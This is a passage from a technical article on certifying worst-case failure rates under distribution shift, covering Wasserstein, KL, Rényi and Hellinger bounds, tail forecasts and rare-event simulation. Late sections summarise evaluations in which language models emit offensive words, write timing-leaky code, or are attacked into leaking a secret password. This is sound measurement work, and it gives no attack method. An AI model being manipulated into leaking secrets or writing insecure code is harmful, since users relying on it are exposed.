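| 0.5 | 10.2% | 1.96% | 0% |
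| 1 | 12.7% | 4.96% | 1% |
| 5 | 32.7% | 15.7% | 10% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For example, at order 2 and a radius of 0.05, the total budget is 1,000 × 0.0025, or 2.5. Moving each of the nearest inputs uses 1 unit of the budget, so the adversary moves two and a half of them. Chu (2026) points out in *Concave Certificates* that, at a given radius, the ball shrinks as the order rises, so the worst case can only fall or stay the same.

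At infinite order, the adversary is equivalent to the earlier attacker who can alter every input by up to ρ. The worst-case failure rate is therefore P(d(X, A) ≤ ρ), the usual *adversarial error* of a classifier. Chu proves this equivalence for test sets and yes-or-no failures. The enlarged-region formula for order 1 has the same form, but replaces ρ with a cut-off u that is usually much larger. In the example of evenly spread tilts, a radius of 0.01 degrees gave a cut-off of 0.2 degrees.

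The order determines which deployments the certificate covers. If a badly adjusted scanner adds 0.1 degrees to the tilt of every form, the shift has a size of 0.1 at every order. If instead one input in a million moves by 100 units and the rest stay the same, the shift has a size of 0.0001 at order 1, 0.1 at order 2 and 100 at infinite order. A certificate of infinite order therefore suits small changes that affect all inputs, but a single input that moves far can put a deployment outside the ball.

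Two conventions can change the figures. Some papers use the squared distance as the moving cost and never take the root, so their radius of 0.05 corresponds to an order-2 radius of about 0.22. Many also give an infinite cost to changing the correct answer, so that only the input can shift. If that cost were 3 instead, every test input in the example would be within 3 of failure, because the adversary could change the correct answer to one the system doesn't give. The order-1 worst case at radius 0.05 would then rise from 1.8% to 2.3%.

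### Searching for failures or proving their absence

The formulas so far assume that the tester knows each input's distance to failure. This distance is easy to find for page tilt, and a short formula gives it for a linear classifier, but it is usually hard to find for a neural network. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) shows that finding the worst change to an input is NP-hard for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common component that outputs zero for any negative value. No known method solves such a problem quickly in every case.

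Testers therefore use approximations. An attack search, such as one that follows the gradient of the loss, looks for a failing input near a given test input. If it finds one at distance 2, the nearest failing input is at distance 2 or less, but the search may have missed a closer one. Attack searches can therefore overstate the distance to failure and understate the worst-case failure rate. Suppose a search estimates every distance in the example at twice its true value, giving 2, 10 and 40. The ten nearest inputs now use 20 of the budget, and the remaining 30 is enough for three more. The calculated worst-case rate is 1.3%, below the true 1.8%.

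Verification methods can instead prove that no failing input lies within some distance of a test input, though the true distance to failure may be larger. Suppose the proved distances are half the true ones, at 0.5, 2.5 and 10. Moving the ten inputs nearest to failure then uses 5 of the total allowed distance of 50, and the remaining 45 is enough to move 18 more, which gives a failure rate of 2.8%. This is a valid upper bound, but looser than the one the true distances would give.

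In general, multiplying all the distances by some factor has the same effect as dividing the radius by it. The two methods are most useful together. A search gives a lower bound on the worst case, because the adversary could make the moves it found, and a proof gives an upper bound. Here the worst-case rate is between 1.3% and 2.8%. Attacks take much less computation than proofs, so it is easy to make the mistake of reporting the search result alone as the "worst case".

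### A bound from one proved distance

A tester does not need the full distance for every input. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, derive a bound that only requires knowing whether each input is safe up to a single distance R, which the tester chooses:

> Q(A) ≤ P(d(X, A) ≤ R) + ρ/R

To see why, we can pair each deployment input Y with the test input X it came from. If Y fails, either X moved by at most R, and so has a failing input within R, or X moved by more than R. The probability of the first case is at most the adversarial error at distance R. The probability of the second is at most ρ/R by Markov's inequality, because the average move is at most ρ.

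In the example, the best choice of R is just below 5. The adversarial error and ρ/R are then both 1%, so the bound is 2%, close to the exact 1.8%. Other choices can give a much worse bound, such as 6% for R = 1. The bound is a simplified version of the dual with the multiplier set to 1/R. The dual counts an input at distance 1 as 0.8 of a failure, because it deducts 0.2 for the distance the input has to move, while the simpler bound counts it as a full failure.

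The tester can count every input without a proof of robustness as a failure and still have a valid bound. This makes the method practical, since a standard certificate against per-input attacks is enough to bound the failure rate under distribution shift too. The bound always includes the ρ/R term, however reliable the system is within distance R. Campi and colleagues estimate the adversarial error itself from the training data, without a separate test set, for models such as support vector regression.

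In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) apply the bound to sets that should contain the future path of a moving system. A failure is a path that leaves the estimated set. In each of five simulated experiments, they fitted the sets to 1,000 paths, then tested them on 3,000 paths with slightly different starting points and disturbances, at a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.0243. The failure rate stayed below the bound for every set shape they tried. They warn that ρ/R can become large for bigger shifts unless R also changes.

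### Lipschitz constants

One way to prove a safe distance is to bound how quickly the model's output can change. A classifier's *margin* on an input is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any other answer, and the classifier fails when the margin is zero or less. If the margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, where L is called a *Lipschitz constant*, then an input with a positive margin m is at least m/L from any failure. For example, a margin of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 6 give a proved safe distance of 0.5.

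A similar bound applies to average losses. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, its average under any distribution in the ball is at most its average under P plus Lρ, whatever the order of the Wasserstein distance. A yes-or-no failure has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps from 0 to 1. However, the failure rate is at most the average of any nonnegative Lipschitz function that is at least 1 on the failure region, and the bound applies to that average. The function (1 − λd(x, A))⁺ in the dual is one such function, with Lipschitz constant λ. Blanchet and Murthy's result can therefore be read as this bound applied to the best such function.

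The certificate can be loose because L has to hold everywhere, including at the model's steepest point, which may be far from any realistic input. For deep networks, researchers usually estimate the constant of each layer and combine the results, which can loosen the certificate further. According to Chu, such global bounds are often conservative. If L is ten times too large in the example, the proved distances are 0.1, 0.5 and 2, and the certificate at a radius of 0.05 rises from 1.8% to 10.2%.

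Using the gradient of the loss at each test input avoids this, but Chu points out that it gives only an approximation for very small radii. The loss may rise more steeply a short distance away, so the result isn't an upper bound.

### Smooth losses

Sinha and colleagues avoid a global Lipschitz constant by using the dual for a general loss ℓ and moving cost c:

> highest average loss = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + E_P[max over z of (ℓ(z) − λc(z, X))] }

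For each test input, we have to find the changed input z that gives the highest loss after subtracting a penalty for the distance moved. For most networks, this objective has many local peaks, and a search can stop at the wrong one. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by limiting how sharply the loss can curve upwards. The penalty is usually λ times the squared distance, so subtracting it adds downward curvature. If λ is large enough, this outweighs the loss's upward curvature and the objective has a single peak. Simple gradient ascent then finds the true maximum.

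The method requires a smooth loss. This rules out ReLUs, which have a sharp corner, so Sinha and colleagues use exponential linear units (ELUs). The method also needs a large penalty λ, which corresponds to a small radius. For a larger radius, the best penalty may be too small for the single-peak argument to hold. A tester can keep the larger penalty, which gives a valid bound that grows quickly with the radius, or use the smaller one without a guarantee that the search has found the peak. Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for small to moderate amounts of robustness.

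They tested the certificate on synthetic data and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It stayed above the worst-case test loss on both, and was nearly exact close to the radius the model achieved in training. The plots omit the sampling-error term, though, and on MNIST the chosen penalty gave a single peak for only 98% of the training images. They concede that the full bound may be too large for security-critical uses, because the sampling-error term grows with the size of the model. They suggest applying the dual directly to a test set, which gives a guarantee about shifts of that set.

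The certificate bounds the average loss, and converting that to a bound on the failure rate also makes it looser. A classifier that answers wrongly assigns the correct answer a probability of at most one half, so its logarithmic loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69. If the certificate limits the average loss to 0.05, the failure rate is at most 0.05/0.69, or about 7%. The true failure rate is probably well below this, because most failing inputs will have a much higher loss than 0.69 and passing inputs contribute some loss too.

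When the loss is unbounded, the transport cost must also grow at least as fast as the loss for the worst case to be finite. For squared error in linear regression and a Wasserstein distance of order 1, the worst case is infinite at any positive radius. Moving a small fraction of the inputs twice as far doubles the transport cost but roughly quadruples their loss, so an adversary can raise the average loss without limit by moving fewer inputs farther.

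### Concave certificates

Chu's method does not require the loss to be smooth or Lipschitz. For each test input, it uses the *growth rate* of the loss, which is the most the loss can rise when that input moves by up to t. The method takes the largest growth rate over all test inputs at each t, then finds the lowest concave curve on or above these values. For order 1, the average loss can increase by at most the height of this curve at ρ.

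The proof uses only the curve's shape. An input's loss can rise by at most the curve's height at the distance the input moves. For a concave curve, the average height over many distances is at most the height at their average, and the average distance is at most ρ. A Lipschitz bound is the special case in which the curve is a straight line.

The benefit is greatest when the loss levels off. A sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4. If the input moves by 8, the Lipschitz bound allows the function to rise by 2, more than its whole range, while Chu's curve allows a rise of 0.96. In a regression experiment on real data, Chu found that a tractable version of the certificate was tighter than Lipschitz and gradient-based estimates.

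The method works less well for yes-or-no failures. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the largest growth rate jumps from 0 to 1 at distance 1, where the inputs nearest to failure can fail. The lowest concave curve above this jump is a straight line from 0 to 1, so the bound at a radius of 0.05 is 5%, well above the exact 1.8%. The bound is loose because it treats all 1,000 inputs as if they could fail as easily as the worst ten. Chu also gives a lower bound that averages over the individual inputs, about 0.4% in this example.

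The exact growth rate of a complex network is also often intractable to calculate. Testers can instead use an adversarial score, a concave upper bound on the growth rate that they build from bounds for each layer, including the attention layers used in language models. This makes the method usable on modern networks, but combining the layers' bounds reintroduces some looseness.

### A wider safety threshold for control systems

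Some systems have a natural measure of how close they came to failure, such as the distance between a car and the edge of the track. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, use this to decide how long a vehicle can follow a fast controller before it must switch to a cautious backup. Their safety function H depends on the random disturbances along the route and is negative when the vehicle fails. The disturbances may shift within a Wasserstein ball of infinite order and radius ρ. If L is a Lipschitz constant of H, then:

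> worst-case probability that H < 0 ≤ P(H ≤ Lρ)

In a ball of infinite order, each shifted disturbance lies within ρ of an original one. If the shifted disturbance causes a failure, H is at most Lρ for the original. A tester can therefore simulate the original disturbances, count every run with H at or below Lρ as a failure, and add a margin for sampling error. This again enlarges the failure region, but it uses a threshold on H, so the tester doesn't have to calculate a distance.

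The method takes little computing time and can run while the vehicle moves. In tests on a simulated vehicle with shifts inside the ball, the chosen switching time met the required failure limit in at least 94% of 100 trials, above the guaranteed 90%. On a simulated racing car with realistic disturbances, Cherenson and colleagues raised the share of half-laps the car completed without leaving the track from 76% to 92%, while its average speed fell by less than 2%.

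The racing result is not a full certificate, however, because the value L = 2 was based on 100 recorded laps rather than a proof, and the car had no formally verified backup controller. Recorded data can miss the conditions under which H changes fastest, so an estimated L may be too low. Like an attack search, an estimate that is too low can make the system look farther from failure than it is.

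## What happens to the bounds when failures are very rare

As failures become rarer, the worst-case bound falls much less than the nominal failure rate measured in testing. With a KL radius of 0.1, cutting the nominal rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion lowers the worst-case rate only from 2.3% to 0.68%. When failures are very rare, the bound depends far more on the radius than on the nominal rate.

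### A Gaussian reference distribution

Wasserstein balls behave in a similar way. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, study a standard Gaussian reference distribution and a convex failure region whose nearest point is at distance r from the centre. The nominal failure rate falls extremely fast as r grows, roughly like e^(−r²/2). They prove that in a ball of order 2 and radius ρ, the worst-case rate eventually falls no faster than

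> (ρ/r)²

The adversary can reach roughly this rate by moving typical inputs to failure. When r is large, each of these is about r away from failure, so moving a fraction (ρ/r)² of all inputs that far uses the whole budget of ρ² for the average squared move. The true worst case is higher because the adversary starts with the inputs nearest to failure.

The table shows this in one dimension, for a system that fails when a standard Gaussian measurement X is r or more. The radius is 0.1, a tenth of the standard deviation.

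| r | Nominal failure rate | Worst-case failure rate | (ρ/r)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.1% | 0.11% |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.66% | 0.063% |
| 5 | 0.000029% | 0.27% | 0.040% |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 0.13% | 0.028% |
| 10 | 8 in 10²⁴ | 0.025% | 0.010% |

In the row for r = 5, by the enlarged-region theorem, the adversary moves every input between some cut-off t and 5 up to 5, where t is the point at which the budget runs out. The average of (5 − X)² over all inputs, with those outside this range contributing zero, must equal 0.1², or 0.01. For a Gaussian, this average is very nearly 26 P(X ≥ t) − (10 − t)φ(t), where φ is the Gaussian density. It reaches 0.01 at t = 2.786. The probability that X is at least 2.786 is 0.27%, about 9,300 times the nominal rate.

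Ordinary shifts of the same size raise the failure rate far less than the worst case does. Adding 0.1 to every measurement also gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, but the failure rate rises only from 2.9 to 4.8 in 10 million. Increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1 is another shift of size 0.1, and it raises the rate to 27 in 10 million. Few natural processes would produce the worst deployment in the ball, where no measurements fall between 2.79 and 5 and 0.27% are either exactly 5 or above it.

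A smaller radius helps, but keeping the worst case within ten times the nominal rate at r = 5 requires a radius of at most about 0.0005 standard deviations. Nobody is likely to know the deployment distribution that precisely.

### Calculating the worst case by simulation

In one dimension the calculation takes a few lines, but with many variables a tester usually has to use simulation to estimate the cut-off distance at which the budget runs out and the probability of the failure region enlarged by that distance. The enlarged region can still have a low probability, so most samples from the reference distribution miss it and give the tester no information.

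Ahn and colleagues instead draw samples close to the enlarged region. They rotate the coordinates so that the nearest failing point lies on the first axis. If the enlarged region begins at distance b from the centre, they set the first coordinate to b + Y/b, where Y comes from a standard exponential distribution, and draw the other coordinates from the usual Gaussian. They then use *importance sampling* to correct for drawing from a different distribution, weighting each sample by its density under the reference distribution divided by its density under the new one.

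The value of b depends on the unknown cut-off, but finding the cut-off takes no extra samples. The method reuses one set of random draws, recalculating their positions and weights for each candidate cut-off until the budget is met. The same draws then give the worst-case failure rate. For a fixed large number of samples, the relative error of plain simulation grows as failures become rarer, but Ahn and colleagues prove that the error of this method shrinks towards zero.

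The first test of the method used a wedge-shaped failure region in two dimensions, with a radius of 0.001 and 10 million samples per run. When the wedge began at distance 5, the worst-case failure rate was 3.08 in a million, more than 300 times the nominal rate of roughly 9 in a billion. Plain simulation had a relative error of about 20% at the 95% confidence level, compared with 0.04% for the new method. The new method took about nine times as long but was still about 25,000 times more efficient. At distance 2, where failures are common enough to sample directly, it was less than four times more efficient.

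The second test used a ball of radius 0.01 and estimated the probability of a large loss on a portfolio of options on five assets. In the rarest case, the worst-case rate was 4.39 in a million, and the method was about 30,000 times more efficient than plain simulation. Exponential twisting, an older importance-sampling method, had a relative error of 0.009% on this portfolio, close to the new method's 0.007%.

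The method and its guarantee cover convex failure regions and Gaussian reference distributions. This suits many problems in finance and queueing, but the failures of a neural network rarely form a convex set. A better simulation calculates the worst case more accurately but doesn't lower the bound.

### Rényi bounds

A tester can get a smaller bound without shrinking the radius to almost nothing by using a distance that penalises large likelihood ratios more heavily than KL divergence does. KL divergence averages only the logarithm of the likelihood ratio L, so enormous ratios barely affect it if they apply to a tiny share of inputs. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain that controlling the mean of ln L is enough for ordinary averages, but rare events require controlling all its moments.

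The *Rényi divergence* of order α provides such control, because it depends on the average of L^α under the reference distribution. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, derive a bound for any event that, in the notation used here, reads:

> Q(A) ≤ p^(1 − 1/α) × (E_P[L^α])^(1/α), for any α > 1

They derive the bound from a more general formula, but it also follows from Hölder's inequality. The failure rate Q(A) is the P-average of L times an indicator that equals 1 on failures and 0 elsewhere. Hölder's inequality bounds this average by a product of two terms, one depending only on L and the other only on the indicator.

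The exponent 1 − 1/α determines how quickly the bound falls as the nominal failure rate p falls. At order 2 the bound falls like the square root of p, so a nominal rate with eight zeros after the decimal point gives a bound with about four. This is essentially the chi-square bound. At order 10 the exponent is 0.9, and in the limit of infinite order the bound becomes kp, the same as for a likelihood-ratio cap. As α approaches 1, the case of KL, the exponent goes to zero and the inequality gives only the trivial bound of 100%. The exact KL bound is tighter, but for very small p it falls only about as fast as 1/ln(1/p).

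The table compares the measures on the earlier example, in which every measurement rises by 0.1 and the system fails when a measurement reaches 5. Each ball is just large enough to include this deployment, whose actual failure rate is 0.000048%.

| Ball | Radius | Worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.040 | 4.0% |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 0.1 | 3.6% |
| Wasserstein, order 2 | 0.1 | 0.27% |
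| Squared Hellinger | 0.0012 | 0.26% |
| KL | 0.005 | 0.073% |
| Chi-square | 0.010 | 0.0054% |
| Rényi, order 55 | 0.005 | 0.000049% |
| Wasserstein, infinite order | 0.1 | 0.000048% |

The Rényi radius follows the convention of Atar and colleagues, who divide log E_P[L^α] by α(α − 1), while other sources divide by α − 1 only. For this shift the Rényi divergence is 0.005 at every order, so the bounds for all orders can be compared using the same radius, and order 55 gives the lowest. The Wasserstein ball of infinite order gives an even lower bound because the shift moves every input by exactly 0.1 towards failure, which is the worst shift that ball allows.

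*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2019) gives a systematic way to choose the best order and adds a matching lower bound. In the example, the two bounds guarantee that moving the mean by 0.1 in either direction leaves the failure rate between 1.6 and 4.9 in 10 million. The paper also shows that the upper bound is informative only if the KL divergence of the deployment distribution is below ln(1/p), the radius at which a KL ball allows 100% failures.

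The same approach shows how sensitive a rare failure rate is to a small change in a model's parameters. At a threshold of 5, raising the mean by a small amount m raises the failure rate by a fraction of about 5.2m. The index that Dupuis and colleagues propose gives an upper limit of 5.5m, which holds for every event at least as probable as the failure. A conventional variance-based bound of the Cramér-Rao type gives about 1,900m. The index also doesn't require a separate simulation for each rare event, so an analyst can use it to find the parameters that hardly matter.

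Rényi bounds become weaker when the deployment distribution has heavier tails than the reference distribution. If the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.1, the likelihood ratio L has no upper limit, and the average of L^α is infinite for α above about 5.8. The best α below that limit gives a bound of 5.3 in a million, about twice the actual failure rate of 2.7 in a million. The smallest KL ball that includes this deployment distribution allows a failure rate of up to 0.13%.

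Justifying the extra information is the hard part in practice. A tester who states a Rényi radius of order 55 is making a strong claim about the most extreme likelihood ratios, where there is almost no data. Birrell and colleagues illustrate the problem with 124 lithium-ion battery failure times, very few of which lie in the tails. Several classical bounds would require a cap on the likelihood ratio, which Birrell and colleagues call untenable in many cases because it forces the deployment tail to shrink at least as fast as the reference tail. They instead let the user state how quickly large likelihood ratios become improbable under the reference distribution, for example according to a power law, and they build the set of deployments from that. The user still has to make an assumption about the tail, but can examine that assumption directly.

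### Heavy-tailed losses

Insurance claims and flood levels often have heavier tails than a Gaussian. The probability of a loss above x then falls like a power x^(−β), where β is the *tail index* and a smaller β means a heavier tail. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, ask what happens to this index in the worst case. For a Wasserstein ball of order 1 with the ordinary distance between losses, they prove that the worst-case probability of a loss above x approaches

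> ρ/x

as x grows, for any reference distribution with a tail index above 1. The tail index of the data drops out completely. If the ground metric is instead the difference between the s-th powers of the losses, the limit is ρ/x^s, provided that s is below β. So the user's choice of metric sets the worst-case tail index.

For f-divergences, the bound still depends on the tail of the reference distribution. Suppose losses are at least 1 and exceed x with probability x^(−β). The table gives the probability of a loss above 100 for two values of the tail index β, with a radius of 0.1 for each ball.

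| | β = 3 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal probability | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| Worst case, KL | 1.2% | 0.79% |
| Worst case, Wasserstein of order 1 | 0.12% | 0.11% |
| Worst case, chi-square | 0.032% | 0.0032% |

The chi-square bound has half the reference distribution's tail index β, so it falls tenfold when the nominal probability falls a hundredfold. The KL bound depends only weakly on β and falls more slowly than any power of x. Rényi balls preserve more of the reference distribution's tail behavior than KL balls do. Jose Blanchet and co-authors showed in 2020 that if the reference distribution has one of the standard extreme-value limits, the worst case in a Rényi ball does too, but with a modified tail index.

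Birghila and colleagues describe the Wasserstein bounds as conservative because the balls contain so many distributions. They also compared Wasserstein and f-divergence bounds on Danish fire insurance claims and concluded that the choice of measure matters. An insurer can't choose between them by fitting the tail more carefully, because a better estimate of β hardly changes the bound under a Wasserstein ball.

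### Nearly identical distributions with different extremes

Two distributions can be very close in both KL divergence and Wasserstein distance and still have very different extremes. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove this by construction in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. Each input has a *risk score* that measures how close the system comes to failure, and the share of test inputs with a score above t is e^(−t), so about one test input in a million scores above 13.8. In deployment, the scores of 2 inputs in a million rise by 23.8, and everything else stays the same.

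The KL divergence of this deployment is about 0.00002 and its Wasserstein distance is about 0.00005. Yet the score that one input in a million exceeds has risen from 13.8 to at least 23.8. If the system fails at scores of 23.8 or more, its failure rate has risen about 44,000-fold, from about 4.5 in 100 billion to 2 in a million. Schwarzer and Niekum show that, far enough into the tail, the same construction can produce any gap in scores, however large, while keeping both distances within any positive limit, however small.

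This is consistent with the KL certificate. The likelihood ratio in the construction takes one value on the failure region and another everywhere else, so this deployment is exactly the worst case in a KL ball of its own radius, and the certificate at that radius would correctly give 2 in a million. The construction shows that a radius that looks negligible can be large compared with the failure rate. The shift would also be hard to detect from deployment data, because a sample of 100,000 inputs would have about a four in five chance of containing none of the raised scores.

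Schwarzer and Niekum also identify assumptions that do limit extreme scores. If scores above some high level become at most k times as common in deployment, the score that one deployment input in N exceeds is at most the score that one test input in kN exceeds. With k = 10 in the example, the one-in-a-million score could rise from 13.8 to at most 16.1. This assumption is weaker than a full likelihood-ratio cap because it limits only how often high scores occur. Restricting the score distribution to a Wasserstein ball of infinite order also limits the extremes, since no one-in-N score can then move by more than the radius.

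### Forecasts from the highest test scores

A tester can also extrapolate from test results without using a ball. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes a way to do this for language models. The tester scores each test prompt by the probability of a bad response, on a doubly logarithmic scale, then takes the ten or so highest scores, plots the logarithm of the share of prompts above each one, and fits a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest score among a much larger number of deployment prompts, even if no test prompt caused a failure.

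The forecast depends on the line staying straight far beyond the data, and on the test set containing the kinds of prompt that cause the worst scores. Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecast on 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The score was the probability that a response began with an offensive word. They tested six Qwen3 models and five Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Each forecast used 44 test prompts, and they repeated every configuration 200 times.

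For all eleven models, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the highest probability in the deployment set was between 5 times (Gemma 3 1B) and 246 times (Gemma 3 27B) the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. These results test a tail forecast rather than a ball bound. The test and deployment prompts came from the same pool, so there was no shift, and the forecast was not presented as an upper limit. The results still show that extrapolating to very rare failures can produce large errors even when the reference distribution is correct.

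The errors don't always go in the same direction. With 5,000 test inputs and 50,000 deployment inputs from WildChat, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores Schwarzer and Niekum tried, including response length and toxicity. They suggest that some of these scores have a natural maximum and the straight line continues past it.

Another experiment tested a deliberate shift, using a game in which Qwen3-0.6B must keep a password secret. When the test and deployment prompts came from the same mixture, the forecast of the highest leak probability was typically off by 1.8 orders of magnitude. The typical error rose to 3.7 orders of magnitude when the test prompts came only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts came from the other kinds. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

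The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model so that the forecast from a small test set matches the highest scores in a larger set, with a restriction that discourages the training from improving the forecast by making the model riskier. In the shifted password game, this reduced the typical error to 0.7 orders of magnitude. However, the training used samples with the same kind of shift, so the experiment provides little evidence about a shift that nobody anticipated.

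### KL divergence as a scale for fine-tuned models

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) also uses the two-coin relation behind the KL certificate, to help measure the rate of rare failures after safety training. Its KL divergence compares the outputs of two models on the same prompts, so it measures a change in the model rather than a shift in its inputs.

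In Reichherzer and colleagues' main example, the language model Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret tokens without revealing information through its running time. It fails if it writes a plain equality test. Even the original model fails so rarely that 2,000 attempts typically contain no failure. Fine-tuning on secure code makes failures rarer, and measuring both rates by counting failures took a few hundred thousand attempts. They therefore reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the model's word probabilities, and continue in that direction beyond the original model until failures are common enough to count.

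Some training runs change the model more than others, so the same step along this path represents a different amount of change for each fine-tuned model. KL divergence from the original model provides a common scale. Reichherzer and colleagues plotted failure rates against it for six fine-tuned versions, three trained towards secure code and three towards failure. The six curves roughly coincided as the failure rate rose by a factor of about 10,000, without any adjustment for individual models.

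The KL divergence between two models' outputs splits exactly into three parts. The main part is the Bernoulli divergence between their failure rates. The other two measure changes among the failing outputs and among the passing outputs. If these two are small, the KL divergence alone roughly determines the failure rate. It is also easy to estimate, because nobody has to judge whether each output is a failure.

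Inverting the Bernoulli divergence would give a true upper bound, as in a KL certificate, if the original model's failure rate were known. Because it is unknown, Reichherzer and colleagues estimate it from the far end of the path, where nearly every output fails and the KL divergence levels off. Ideally, the divergence levels off at the natural logarithm of one over the original failure rate, which is 11.5 for a rate of 1 in 100,000. In practice, changes among the failing outputs raise this level, so the estimated failure rate is too low.

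Reichherzer and colleagues therefore use the result only to decide how far to amplify the failures. At the chosen point, they label 1,024 outputs, use the failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate is changing, and extrapolate back to the original and fine-tuned models. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates down to a few in 100,000. The other four included one that was five times too high and one that was about eight times too low. The method estimates the failure rate but does not bound it, and they caution that the KL scale does not certify the extrapolation.

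## Certificates that treat the model as a black box

A Wasserstein certificate requires either each input's distance to failure or a limit on how sharply the model's output can change. Both are hard to obtain for a large network, and impossible for a tester who can only send the model inputs and read its answers. Weber and colleagues therefore built a certificate from test results alone. It requires only that the loss has a known maximum, which is always true when the loss counts failures. They measure the shift by Hellinger distance. Their radius r is the distance, not its square, so r = 0.1 corresponds to a squared Hellinger radius of 0.01.

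### Distributions as unit vectors

The square roots of the input probabilities under P form a vector with one coordinate for each possible input. The vector has length 1 because the probabilities add up to 1. Q gives a unit vector in the same way, and the inner product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is 1 − H²(Q, P). The vectors are identical when the distributions are identical, and they are at right angles when no input is possible under both. A limit on the Hellinger distance between P and Q therefore limits the angle between their vectors.

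Let M be the maximum loss, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the loss under P. The *headroom* on an input is M minus the loss on that input. Weber and colleagues form a third vector by multiplying each coordinate of P's vector by the headroom on the corresponding input. The *Gram matrix* of the three vectors is the 3 × 3 table of their inner products with each other and with themselves. Its determinant is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the three vectors, so it can't be negative.

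For a distribution at distance r, the values of M, μ, σ and r fix every entry in the table except x, the inner product of Q's vector with the third vector. The determinant is a quadratic in x that opens downwards, so x must lie between the two roots. The lower root gives:

> x ≥ (1 − r²)(M − μ) − σ√s, where s = r²(2 − r²)

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, x² is at most the average headroom under Q times the average headroom under P. Dividing by the average under P gives a lower limit on the headroom under Q, and therefore an upper limit on the loss:

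> average loss under Q ≤ μ + 2σ√(s(1 − s)) + s(M − μ − σ²/(M − μ))

The last step works only if the lower limit on x is not negative. At larger radii, a tester has to use the maximum loss M instead.

Using the standard deviation as well as the mean makes the bound tighter. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers scored for harm from 0 to 10, the mean is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.89. At r = 0.1, the bound on the average score is 0.63, close to the exact worst case of 0.60. The best bound from the mean alone is 0.76.

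### Failure rates and the floor

For yes-or-no failures the mean is p, the variance is p(1 − p) and the maximum is 1, so the bound becomes:

> Q(A) ≤ p + 2√(s(1 − s)p(1 − p)) + s(1 − 2p), for r² ≤ 1 − √p

This is the exact two-coin answer for a Hellinger ball, multiplied out, so ignoring how the model works does not loosen the bound. Geometrically, P's vector makes an angle φ with the directions of the passing inputs, where sin²φ = p. The adversary can turn the vector by up to θ, where cos θ = 1 − r². Turning it by the full θ directly towards the failing inputs gives the highest failure rate, sin²(φ + θ). With p = 1% and r = 0.1, the angles are 5.7 and 8.1 degrees, and the worst-case failure rate is 5.7%. The formula holds until the angles add up to 90 degrees, where the worst-case failure rate reaches 100%.

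| Hellinger radius r | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.6% | 2.9% | 0.65% | 0.50% |
| 0.1 | 20.0% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 32.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 46.4% | 25.4% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 74.8% | 53.7% | 44.7% | 43.8% |

The last column is the floor set by entirely new failures, r²(2 − r²). At r = 0.1, reducing the nominal rate from 1 in 10,000 to zero lowers the certificate only from 2.3% to 2.0%. A user who needs a certificate below 1 in 10,000 would have to justify a radius under about 0.007, however well the system performs in testing.

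### The version for a finite test set

A tester can only estimate the mean and variance from a sample. A Hellinger ball around the sample would be of little use for continuous inputs, because every continuous distribution is at the maximum distance of 1 from any finite set of points. Weber and colleagues keep the ball around P and use upper confidence limits for the mean and standard deviation. With n test inputs and a permitted error probability δ, they raise the sample mean by M√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) and the sample standard deviation by M√(2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1)). Both limits, and therefore the certificate computed from them, hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

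Suppose a system fails on 10% of its test inputs. At r = 0.1 and 99% confidence, the certificate is 22.4% with 10,000 test inputs and 25.5% with 2,000. It would be 20.0% if the true failure rate before the shift, p, were known exactly. For a system with no failures in 10,000 inputs, the certificate is 4.5%. An exact binomial limit on p would reduce this to 2.6%, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no failure follows from p and needs no separate limit.

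The combined formula in the main text of the 2022 paper omits part of the allowance for sampling error in the mean, so at radius zero it returns the measured average with no allowance. Substituting the two limits, as the paper's appendix describes, restores the missing term, which is 1.6 percentage points for 10,000 inputs at 99% confidence.

### Controlled tests on image and text classifiers

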